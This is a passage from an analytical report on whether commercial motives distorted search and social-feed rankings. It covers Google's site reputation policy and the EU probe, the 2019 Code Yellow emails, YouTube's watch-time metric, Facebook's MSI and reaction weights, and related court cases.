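Even a proven difference in speed could have explanations other than favouritism. A company with money can pay people to find and remove bad links in days, while a hobbyist may need months. Users also lose out when a well-known site is missing, since someone who types "Interflora" presumably wants Interflora, just as the person in Brin and Page's example wanted the airline. A researcher would need Google's records to separate these explanations from favouritism, including the date of each reconsideration request, the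 offence, the state of the clean-up and what the company spent on adverts.

### The site reputation policy

In March 2024 Google announced a policy against what people in the search business call "parasite SEO" (SEO is search engine optimisation, the work of getting pages to rank higher). A company pays a trusted website, often a newspaper, to host its coupons or casino reviews so that they benefit in search rankings from the reputation the newspaper earned with its journalism.

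Google began enforcing the policy in the US in May 2024. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reported that enforcement then spread to parts of Europe and, in January 2025, to German sites. Google tightened the policy's wording later in 2024. Some hosts had argued that they were closely involved in producing the pages, through licensing deals or part-ownership. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) states that "no amount of first-party involvement" changes the nature of such content.

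The policy allows work by outsiders, such as freelance articles, and properly marked affiliate links, which pay the site a commission on sales. A page breaks the rules only if the site publishes it to exploit the site's existing ranking signals. Google judges that intent without taking the site's account at face value.

An owner who hides the offending pages from Google must still file a request to have a manual action under this policy lifted. Moving them to another folder on the same site may look like evasion and lead to broader penalties. Moving them to a new domain with no reputation is usually fine, but a redirect from the old address can bring the problem back.

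Publishers objected that Google was punishing them for an ordinary way of making a living. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises their complaint that news organisations depend on sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, and that a manual demotion could remove one from search almost overnight. The two sides disagree about how well a newspaper's reputation predicts the quality of its coupon page. The newspaper's name is useful information if editors check the coupons carefully, but it misleads readers if the newspaper has only rented out the space.

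In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that restricts how the largest technology companies use their power. The investigation is separate from the Google Shopping case, which is about Google favouring its own service. Kirkwood (2025), in *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation Into Google's Search Policy*, says the main legal question is whether Google gives businesses "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" access to its search engine. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the DMA up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

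Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, wanted to make sure that publishers weren't "losing out on important revenues at a difficult time for the industry", according to The Star's *Google hit with EU antitrust investigation into its spam policy* (2025). An EU official told EUobserver, in *EU probes Google for punitive demotions of news rankings*, that demotion significantly affected publishers' visibility and therefore their income. Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search at Google, called the investigation misguided and said it risked "rewarding bad actors and degrading the quality of search results".

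Google nevertheless looked for a settlement. Business Standard's *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reported that by May 2026 Google had proposed changes and the Commission was collecting comments on them. On 28 August, Google announced the outcome in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). From 30 August, manual actions under this policy would stop affecting searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) but would continue to apply everywhere else.

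For European searches, Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site so that it ranks independently. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares this to withdrawing a subsidy. The separation is similar to what Google did with Penguin ten years earlier. The section loses the benefit of the main site gradually, as the ranking systems learn to treat it as independent, according to the revised policy quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026).

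Suppose a coupon section would get 100 visits a day on its own website and 300 on a newspaper's, and a manual action would cut this to 20. If the chance of getting caught is p, the section can expect 300 − 280p visits a day on the newspaper's site. That's more than 100 as long as p is below about 71%, so stricter enforcement could make the arrangement pointless. If Google instead ranks a section it catches separately from the newspaper, bringing it back to 100 visits, the section never does worse than on its own site, however often Google catches it. But a mistaken manual action would take away four-fifths of the visits an honest section deserved, while a mistaken separation would take away only the boost from the newspaper's site.

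Google also promised European sites faster and more detailed answers to reconsideration requests, and eligible sites can now take a dispute to mediation. It lifted its earlier manual actions for European searches and said it wouldn't use them as a ranking signal there. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* (2026) reported that Google was still emailing site owners about this change about two months later.

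Outlook Business' *Google Tweaks Search Spam Rules In Europe After EU Antitrust Probe* quotes a Commission spokesman welcoming "the repeal of this policy". The spokesman also said that the Commission would monitor whether the replacement complies with the DMA. "Repeal" overstates the change, since the policy remains in force in the rest of the world and Google still defends it. As of early September, the Commission had not fined Google over the policy.

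In its announcement, Google said the reversal followed discussions with the Commission and repeated its worry that the DMA could stop it from protecting its results. Publishers' revenue influenced the decision through a regulator, and Google avoided the risk of a very large fine. The reversal would be a commercial distortion only if European results also got worse.

*Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), published by ITIF, an American think tank that opposes the Digital Markets Act (DMA), argues that the policy change could make search worse for Europeans. It cites a survey in which 33% of European consumers said that online search had declined since the law took effect. But the survey dates from spring 2025, more than a year before Google changed the policy, so it can't be evidence of the change's effects. The same page can now carry a penalty for someone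 searching in Boston and none for someone in Berlin, so Google could run a better test by comparing how satisfied people in both places were with such pages before and after 30 August.

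## 2019: Google's search revenue shortfall and the disputed rollback of penalties

In early 2019 Google's search adverts were earning less than planned, and the executives responsible for them pressed the teams behind the search engine and the Chrome browser for help. Their emails became public through *United States of America et al v. Google LLC* (2020), an antitrust case the US government filed in October 2020. Critics have since used the emails to support a more serious accusation, that in March 2019 Google reversed its demotion of low-quality websites to make more money.

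### The demand for more searches

In *Getting ridiculous* (2019), Ben Gomes, Google's head of search, Nick Fox, who ran its product side, and Shashi Thakur, who led much of its engineering, argued during the first week of February about what to promise the finance and advertising teams. On 1 February, finance had asked for about three million more daily users on desktop computers, two million in the US and one million in Germany. That was less than 0.2% of the company's headline target of 1.85 billion, but Thakur wrote that he could not adjust the number of users so finely. He said the adverts team could tweak a model until it delivered the promised revenue, while his own team could only improve the product and watch measures that tended to move with usage. He added, "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads."

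Fox compared Google to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. The adverts team was in charge of price (revenue per search) and the search team of quantity (the number of searches). He agreed with the adverts team that his own side, search, wasn't doing all it could to maximise quantity, but he still thought its approach was the right one. The adverts team's approach had produced strong revenue growth, along with "2.5 screens of ads" on phones.

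One proposed company goal was to increase commercial searches by 2% in 2019. Jerry Dischler, a vice president in charge of adverts, confirmed in *Dischler Testimony* (2023) that Google shows adverts only on searches with commercial intent. More searches for facts such as the capital of France therefore wouldn't have increased advert revenue.

Thakur objected that people may need fewer searches on a better search engine. He compared Google to a shopping mall, where each shop is a task, each product viewed is a search, and each purchase is a click on an advert. His team wanted people to return to the mall often but finish quickly in each shop, which could mean viewing fewer products per visit, even if they eventually bought more.

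Fox suggested that only changes that raised commercial searches should count towards the goal, and that changes that made searching more efficient should be ignored. He wanted the changes that counted to look good on other metrics too. Thakur replied that the two kinds of change work against each other in the same product. If one change added 3% to searches and another saved people 2% of their searches by answering them sooner, Fox's method would credit the team with 3% for the first change and nothing for the second, although searches had risen by only about 1%.

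On 4 February, the growth figure was removed from the company-wide goals because a colleague feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations. Thakur still thought the search and adverts teams should keep a growth figure between themselves.

The pressure dated back to at least 2017. Search Engine Journal's *Emails Show Google Search & Ad Execs Working Together To Increase Ad Revenue* describes a document from that year that mentions talk of giving the search team "query quotas", which the team feared would lead to "unnatural search experiences".

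### The Code Yellow

On 5 February, Dischler and Shiv Venkataraman, who ran engineering for search adverts, declared a "Code Yellow", an internal emergency. Their notice, forwarded in Fisher and Dischler (2019), *Search revenue code yellow*, gave three causes for the shortfall. Searches were growing much more slowly than forecast, particularly on desktop computers. Changes meant to raise advert revenue were launching slightly later than the year before. Some advertisers and industries, including financial services and cars, were spending less than hoped.

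Dischler and Venkataraman asked the search and Chrome teams to each name one person to lead an urgent analysis of the missing searches. They didn't ask for any change to ranking. According to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads*, Google reassigned engineers from both teams to find out why searches had slowed. A core group would meet three times a week until revenue matched the forecast for at least a week and the ads team was on track to meet its launch targets. Dischler and Venkataraman told recipients not to spread the news, partly because Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

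Gomes objected the next day, writing to Fox that search was "getting too close to the money" and "too involved with ads for the good of the product and company". He was happy to help find out why Google was losing searches, but not to help with lost revenue. But he still thought growth in searches was worth aiming for, and he said he could be persuaded either way about how much of the work to take on.

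The Code Yellow ended in March, in its seventh week. The emails that followed are in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of adverts, told Gomes that "heroic RPM engineering" had dealt with the revenue problem. RPM is revenue per thousand searches, so in Fox's terms the adverts team had made up the shortfall through price. If searches are 5% below plan, earning 5.3% more from each one closes the gap. An operator can raise RPM with better-matched adverts, more adverts or higher prices, and Raghavan didn't say which. He warned that searches were still weak and that the annual plan would need "drastic steps on the query side".

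Gomes drafted an annoyed reply, which he showed to Fox and Thakur but, as far as he remembered, never sent to Raghavan. He wrote that Google could easily get more searches in the short term "in user-negative ways", such as turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. Someone whose typing error goes uncorrected has to search again, much as Bing's users did when a bug gave them poor results. If the company wanted to use such methods, he wrote, it should discuss them. He also argued that judging launches by the number of searches would have a "subtly bad effect" even if everyone had agreed not to use those methods. A team that never deliberately harms users can still end up choosing the versions that make users search more.

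In court in October 2023, Gomes said he had written the draft in a moment of annoyance and would never have considered doing those things. He said that the advertising side also wanted to keep users for the long run, and that Google could directly increase searches only by making search better. That last claim is hard to reconcile with his draft. The draft is better evidence than his testimony of what he thought Google could do, because he wrote it to close colleagues before there was a lawsuit, but it isn't evidence that Google did those things.

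In court, he made the same objection to the metric as he had in the emails. He had never liked using the number of searches to measure growth, because some changes that are good for users reduce it. He and Raghavan eventually agreed on a replacement, "semantic user needs", which groups similar searches. Someone who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" has made two searches but has one need. If Google answered the first search well enough to make the second unnecessary, the number of searches would fall but the number of needs would stay the same.

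This removes most of the reward for making people repeat themselves. But like Bing's sessions per user, it measures use rather than user welfare. It also depends on software recognising when two differently worded searches have the same purpose.

### What separates search from adverts

Google says its adverts don't affect its ordinary, or "organic", results. Dischler testified that the organic team operates independently and takes no data from the adverts team to influence its ranking. Google cited this testimony in its 2024 reply to the technology writer Ed Zitron, who called it an evasion in *In Response To Google*.

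Dischler testified about data, but Gomes and his colleagues had been arguing about targets. Targets can shape a ranking even when its formula doesn't include revenue, so Dischler's testimony could be entirely accurate and still not answer the criticism.

A Google presentation from April 2019 described a "strong separation between Ads and Search" but also said that the two teams were "working together to recapture this commercial intent". Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads* points out that this needn't be sinister, since the teams might have been trying to show more accurate adverts.

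### Dischler's email about a rollback

Dischler also sent an email asking whether it was worth "reconsidering a rollback", which sounds like a request to restore demoted websites. He sent it on 3 May 2019, more than seven weeks after Google's March core update, according to the exhibit list in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2023). Zitron, who cites the email, at one point dates it 3/5/2019 (5 March in US format), which would put it a week before the update.

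The rollback that Dischler (2019) requested in *Important SQV Update* involved Chrome's address bar, not search penalties. He asked Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, to undo changes that had been live for seven months. In an experiment, users searched more when Chrome removed the changes. Sabharwal wrote that everyone agreed that undoing them would make the product worse, and people in the experiment had complained on Reddit about what they took to be a bug. In the "search ranking" experiments mentioned in the same emails, Chrome planned to show more search suggestions in the address bar and move them higher. Search Engine Journal took this as a plan to change Google's search ranking, but Sabharwal described a change to the browser.

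Even so, the emails are damaging because they document a commercial motive for a proposal that the people discussing it believed would make Chrome worse. Dischler explained that the sales team was about to miss its quota for the second quarter in a row and that the share price could suffer. He wrote that he hadn't pushed harder for the rollback because he didn't want the message to be that "the Ads team needs revenue". Sabharwal resisted, offering other ways to increase searches and suggesting that they decide about the rollback two weeks later.

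Dischler also said the search team was helping to speed up the launch of a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive". So the need for revenue influenced the timing of at least one change to the results page, but that doesn't show that the layout was bad for users or changed the order of results.

### Did the March 2019 core update restore suppressed sites?

In *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024), Zitron blamed Raghavan for the decline of Google's results and argued that the March 2019 core update had brought back sites Google had previously suppressed. Unlike the penalties for particular offences described earlier, a core update is a broad revision of how Google ranks websites, so a site can fall in one update without having broken any rule and rise in the next without Google having lifted a penalty.

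GSQi's *The March 12, 2019 Google Core Algorithm Update* dates the release to exactly five weeks after the Code Yellow began, which suggests the two may be connected. Google had made three large core updates in 2018, in March, August and late September, and many sites had lost much of their traffic.

Some of these sites recovered in March 2019. Brett Tabke, who founded a forum for website owners, thought Google might be rolling back "a few of the last updates". Search Engine Journal's *Data Confirms Why Google March 2019 Update Feels Like a Rollback* then reported a finding by the marketing-data company Sistrix that 75% of the winners in its UK data had lost rank in earlier updates, but concluded that a rollback was highly unlikely. Schwartz's article of 18 March 2019 likewise said in its headline that the update had many reversals but was not itself a reversal.

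Chance alone could produce a figure similar to 75%. Suppose a site's quality stays the same and each update measures it with a new random error. The site has one score before a 2018 update, a second after it and a third after March 2019. The six possible orders of these scores are equally likely. In three of them the site gains in March 2019, and in two of those three it had lost in 2018. Two-thirds of the winners would therefore be earlier losers, even if Google had reversed nothing. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low measurement to be followed by a higher one. If a site counted as an earlier loser for falling in either of two updates, the share would be 92%.

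Sistrix reported that earlier core updates had affected 70% of the sites that lost in March 2019, and Search Engine Journal took this to mean that those sites had lost before too. As a further test, the table compares that reading with two simple explanations, each assuming a single earlier update.

| | Winners that had lost before | Losers that had lost before |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rollback | 100% | 0% |
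| Random error only | 67% | 33% |
| Sistrix's UK data, as Search Engine Journal reads them | 75% | 70% |

On this reading, sites that had lost earlier were almost as common among those that fell as among those that rose, so an earlier loss hardly predicted which way a site would move. This pattern looks nothing like a rollback and suggests that some sites are more sensitive to core updates than others.

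But "affected" could also include sites that had gained. If all of the 70% had gained earlier, the pattern would look more like a reversal, though it would also be close to what random error produces. Either way, the data come from one country and can't rule out a partial rollback mixed with other changes.

Google may also have restored sites on purpose for innocent reasons. The 2018 updates may have demoted good sites by mistake, and some owners had more than five months after the last of them to improve their pages.

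Google called Zitron's claim "baseless speculation" in a statement published by Search Engine Roundtable. It said the update was designed to improve results and hadn't rolled back its quality or anti-spam protections. Zitron replied that if a change increases traffic to previously suppressed sites, it can only be interpreted as a rollback. This reasonably describes what happened to those sites, but it doesn't establish whether the results got worse or whether Google acted for the money.

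The emails give some reason to doubt that Google released the update to increase searches. Raghavan was still complaining about weak search numbers later in March, and Dischler was still short of searches in May, so the update didn't solve the problem. Gomes, who was in charge of search at the time, had also objected in writing to using searches as a target. Neither point is conclusive, since the plan may have failed and Gomes may have been overruled.

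In his reply to Google, Zitron cites no email about the core update itself. The pressure to produce more searches and the recovery of many demoted sites are both documented, but the claim that the pressure caused the recovery is an inference based mostly on timing.

Google's launch records could settle the question. They would show when work on the update began, how human raters judged the new results, how the update affected searches and revenue in A/B tests, and what the people who approved the launch wrote to one another. If the main changes were ready before February, or if raters clearly preferred the new results, Zitron's account would be much less plausible. If raters preferred the old results and managers launched the update anyway because it increased the number of searches, the update would be a documented case of commercial distortion.

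### The 2024 ruling on prices and quality

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text adverts shown with the results, through deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google appealed in January 2026.

During the trial, Search Engine Land expressed concern that Google was raising advert prices to meet quarterly revenue goals. Mehta found that Google had charged more for text adverts than a competitive market would have allowed, and that it could raise prices without much fear of losing advertisers. These findings make it more plausible that the "RPM engineering" of 2019 included higher prices, although the phrase could equally refer to better-matched adverts.

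Mehta also cited a 2020 Google study, which indicated that the company wouldn't lose search revenue even if it significantly reduced the quality of its search product. He treated this as a sign of monopoly power. Bing, with a much larger rival, had more to fear from poor results. Mehta did not find that Google had deliberately made its organic results worse to earn more, and he recognised Google as the best search engine available. The study came a year after the Code Yellow, so it can't have influenced what Google's managers decided in March 2019.

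## 2012 to 2026: engagement weights and withdrawn demotions in social feeds

Google's managers disagreed about whether their search team should try to increase usage. YouTube and Facebook designed their rankings to increase usage, so their internal disagreements were mostly about which kind of usage to count.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube recommended videos to get as many views as possible. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, machine learning had greatly increased views, which at first felt like a success. But people often switched videos without finishing them, partly because the recommendations weren't what they wanted.

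In March 2012, YouTube began favouring suggestions that led people to watch more, counting both the suggested video and whatever they watched after it. In October, it made the same change to its search results. Suppose YouTube shows each of two thumbnails to 1,000 people. A misleading one gets 100 clicks, but those viewers leave after 30 seconds on average. An honest one gets 40 clicks, and those viewers stay for an average of five minutes. The honest video ranks higher on watch time, with 200 minutes to 50, despite getting fewer views.

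YouTube's daily views fell by about 20% in one day. Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations, told Business Insider that the change was "controversial and terrifying". But YouTube reported that watch time rose immediately. It took this as a sign that viewers were happier, and said that more watching gave its partners more opportunities to earn money. YouTube shares advertising income with those partners, so it also had a commercial motive. Still, watch time was probably a better guide to user welfare than clicks, because it gave creators less reason to mislead people.

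Watch time counts an hour that someone regrets the same as an hour they value. According to Fortune (2019), YouTube changed its recommendations again in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Goodrow explained in 2021 that YouTube asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted the time as valued only if they gave four or five. Because few people answer surveys, it trained a model to predict the ratings other viewers would have given.

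YouTube added surveys to measure stated preference but kept using watch time. In 2019 it was working on two company-wide metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time", and hadn't yet settled how to calculate the second. Fortune says that YouTube uses such metrics to set staff pay and decide how to build its software.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passively watching videos. He cited research on well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

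The public learned of another reason in 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used them in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* to report that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist later wrote that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined".

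Facebook responded with a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI), which gave points for each action. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the point values for the first half of 2018 from an internal note.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

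"Significant" meant roughly five or more different words, although a photo or video was enough for a message or reshare. (Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for event replies, 5 points for some and 30 for others.) Facebook could multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a stranger's five-word insult could still earn 9 points.

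Facebook chose these values in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also used experiments in which some people's posts had been given extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts those people would write. The weights therefore reflected both what users said they valued and what kept them posting.

Those aims could conflict. Many survey respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet MSI gave a reshare with a few added words the same weight as a thoughtful comment. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI wasn't a "sea change", since the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She also said the company had tested three versions before launch.

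The new metric slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Zuckerberg had predicted that people would spend less time there, and reports differ on whether they did. Hagey and Horwitz say they did, but Metz describes a November 2019 research note that lists time in the News Feed and revenue among the measures that rose during 2018. The two accounts may cover different parts of the year.

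Facebook's later adjustments are better evidence of the metric's purpose. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September it was adding more video to feeds in 11 countries, although Zuckerberg had presented MSI as a remedy for too much video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions". When data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had got worse. Facebook seems to have decided how heavily to rely on MSI based more on growth than on whether people found their interactions meaningful.

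### Staff warnings about outrage

Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that the new formula was rewarding divisive posts. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and had lost traffic after the change, so he wasn't neutral. But in November a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when they drew more negative comments.

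Political parties also adapted. One Polish party told Facebook that the change had led it to shift its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their own campaigns, and it is hard to tell from outside data how much the formula mattered. Figures showed that angry reactions dominated many news pages in 2019, but Nieman Lab pointed out that the same material might have risen without Facebook's help.

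Facebook's data scientists traced much of the trouble to "downstream MSI", a part of the score that predicted how many comments and reshares a post would collect as it passed from person to person. If a friend reshared a false story, the algorithm could put it near the top of your feed, even if you were unlikely to react to it, because it predicted that your friends would argue about it. Early tests showed that lowering downstream MSI for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020.

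Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed going further. After meeting Zuckerberg, she wrote to colleagues in April 2020 that he was open to testing the approach, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This is the clearest record of engagement taking priority over a proposed fix. By then, Facebook's researchers had spent more than a year collecting evidence that MSI rewarded outrage, which would have weakened any claim by Zuckerberg that he was defending well-being, the metric's official purpose. He reportedly mentioned engagement and not money, but nearly all of the company's $86 billion of revenue in 2020 came from selling users' attention to advertisers. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, replied that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with that.

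### Five points for anger

Facebook added five emoji reactions in 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 it counted each one as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes how the company cut the weight of the angry reaction from 5 to 4 in 2018, to 1.5 in 2020, and to zero in September of that year. Counting only these actions, a post with 100 likes and 80 angry reactions would have scored 500 in 2017 and 100 after the last cut.

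Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the newspaper's article for concentrating on anger when all five reactions had the same weight. Reason (2021) similarly noted that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. These are fair objections to the claim that Facebook set out to promote anger. But in 2019 Facebook's data scientists found angry reactions "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content, so the weight could matter a great deal for those posts while hardly affecting the average one.

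In July 2019 Facebook staff began circulating a proposal to count each of several reactions as one like, or as nothing. A later version kept love and sad at a weight of 4 because they were safer. Facebook dropped the worldwide plan at the last minute. An employee wrote afterwards that "the voice of caution won out" by not distinguishing between emotions. Employees had also argued that anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. The recorded reason for keeping the weight is therefore reluctance to judge people's feelings, and a commercial motive is only suspected.

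Public relations influenced the final cut to the weight. According to a July 2020 document, the team asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", and chose 0. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change. The higher weight, which Facebook had kept for three years, had apparently brought it no benefit, at least by the end.

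Facebook was meanwhile demoting posts that its software judged harmful, often by halving their scores. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. The demotions were still in place, but a post with a billion points would outrank everything else in the feed even after its score was halved.

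### The emergency measures of 2020

Around the US presidential election of November 2020, Facebook made 63 temporary changes, which it called "break glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The *New York Times* reported that one of them gave more weight to Facebook's internal score for the quality of news publishers. In December Facebook confirmed to the newspaper that it had ended this change, and said it had always planned to.

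After rioters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook restored safety measures that it had withdrawn. It also capped the weight on live video at 60, where the weight had previously gone as high as 600. Facebook returned to its earlier algorithm in March, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

The official reason for the withdrawal was that the emergency had passed. But some employees claimed, in internal documents and interviews, that Facebook ended the measures in the interest of growth, according to Horwitz's book *Broken Code*, as cited in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024). Their claim is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, but it isn't a record of the decision. Emergency settings may also hold back many legitimate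 posts, which would be a reason to end them regardless of growth.

### The experiment that overlapped with them

At the same time, Facebook was running an experiment with academic researchers, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the experiment replaced the usual feed of some consenting users with one that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. The researchers found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge over the three months.

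The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues objected that the emergency measures had changed the algorithmic feed partway through the experiment, so the result may not show that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. Using another Facebook dataset, they estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% while the measures could have been active, and argued that this might explain a considerable part of the difference.

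A rough calculation shows how much of the gap the emergency measures could explain. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share is about 59. If the measures had cut that share by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have produced about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). But the measures started around 3 November and covered only about 50 of the 90 days, so the figure would be nearer 68. On these estimates, the normal algorithm would have shown 22% to 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less.

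So the objection weakens the original result without reversing it, if the two figures are comparable. They may not be, because Guess and colleagues counted any post from a source that fact-checkers had caught sharing false claims at least twice, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets with poor ratings for accuracy. A surge in false claims after the election could also have hidden some of the measures' effect, in which case the normal algorithm would look worse than these figures suggest.

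Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their paper had warned readers about this. They stood by their overall conclusions. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Meta had funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but had no right to approve the paper before publication.

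Another experiment from the same collaboration bears on whether withdrawing demotions hurts users. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that researchers removed posts by repeat offenders from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70% in those feeds, but the volunteers' beliefs and trust in the media didn't measurably change.

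This is only partly reassuring. The treatment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, in addition to the effect of the emergency measures. Harmful exposure was also very concentrated. Among the most exposed 2.5% of accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content from pages and groups. The estimates for heavy consumers were less precise, so an effect on them would have been harder to detect.

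### Meta's reversals in 2025

In August 2021, after user surveys and criticism over the Capitol riot, Facebook said it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed their benefits for sensitive subjects. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a fall in news visibility over those years to ranking changes.

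On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would bring political content back into people's feeds and end its fact-checking programme in the US. Until then, Meta had demoted posts that its outside fact-checkers rated false. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global policy, said that Meta was demoting too many posts merely because its software predicted they might break the rules, and that it would drop most of those demotions.

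Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had been politically biased and that Meta's systems made too many mistakes. He acknowledged that Meta would now catch less harmful content, and he called the recent elections a cultural turning point. Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency and had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, told reporters that the changes were "probably" a response to his threats. The evidence points mainly to a political motive, along with a technical concern about errors. Meta also had commercial reasons to please the new government, which was suing it in an antitrust case, but their influence on the changes is suspected rather than documented.

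Meta ended fact-checking in the US in April 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. Notes reduce resharing once they appear, according to the University of Technology Sydney, but they usually appear after a post has gone viral. Meta also said it wouldn't demote posts for having a note. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board judged the system an inadequate substitute for fact-checking. The researchers behind the removal experiment warned that exposure to falsehoods in the US "could increase considerably".

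### Links on X

In October 2023, Elon Musk publicly gave a commercial reason why posts with links get less attention on X. He wrote that the algorithm tries to maximise the time people spend on X, and people who click on links leave. He has also said that no explicit rule limits links, and he advised users to describe the page in the main post and put the link in a reply.

If there was no such rule, links did badly because the score rewards time on X, not because they carried a penalty in the strict sense. The formula would favour a post that holds a reader for 20 seconds over one that sends them away after three seconds to an article they are glad to have read. This fits the definition of commercial distortion well, although plenty of links also lead to spam, and Musk said his advice would discourage lazy linking.

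In October 2025, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a test in which a linked page opened inside the app with the post's buttons still visible. His explanation was technical. The old browser window covered the post, so people forgot to like or reply, and the algorithm couldn't tell whether the link was any good. The new design also keeps readers inside X, so it lets the company promote links without giving up as much of their time. (In a 2023 experiment that Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes, the algorithm appeared to demote traditional media, though links may not have been the reason.)

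### What the trials of 2025 and 2026 revealed

The US government lost its antitrust case against Meta in November 2025. Judge James Boasberg's ruling noted that Americans now spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. Seven years after Zuckerberg promised to put friends and family first, Meta relied on these figures in its defence to show that it competes with video apps such as TikTok.

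Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. One, in New Mexico, found thousands of violations of the state's consumer law and set a penalty of $375 million. WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the state telling jurors that the output of Meta's algorithms "is meant to be engagement and time spent for kids". Meta's lawyer replied that the company invests in safety partly because it is good for business.

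A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and running their platforms. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said the apps had harmed her as a child, and held Meta responsible for 70%. The jurors weren't unanimous. Meta said no single app can explain a teenager's mental health, and it appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Google also said it would appeal, and called YouTube a streaming platform rather than a social media site.

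Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes some of the documents behind the verdict. According to one internal memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age is 13. According to another document, Meta had to attract children before their teenage years if it wanted to "win big with teens". These documents record Meta's commercial aim of attracting young users, but not how it set the weights in its feeds.

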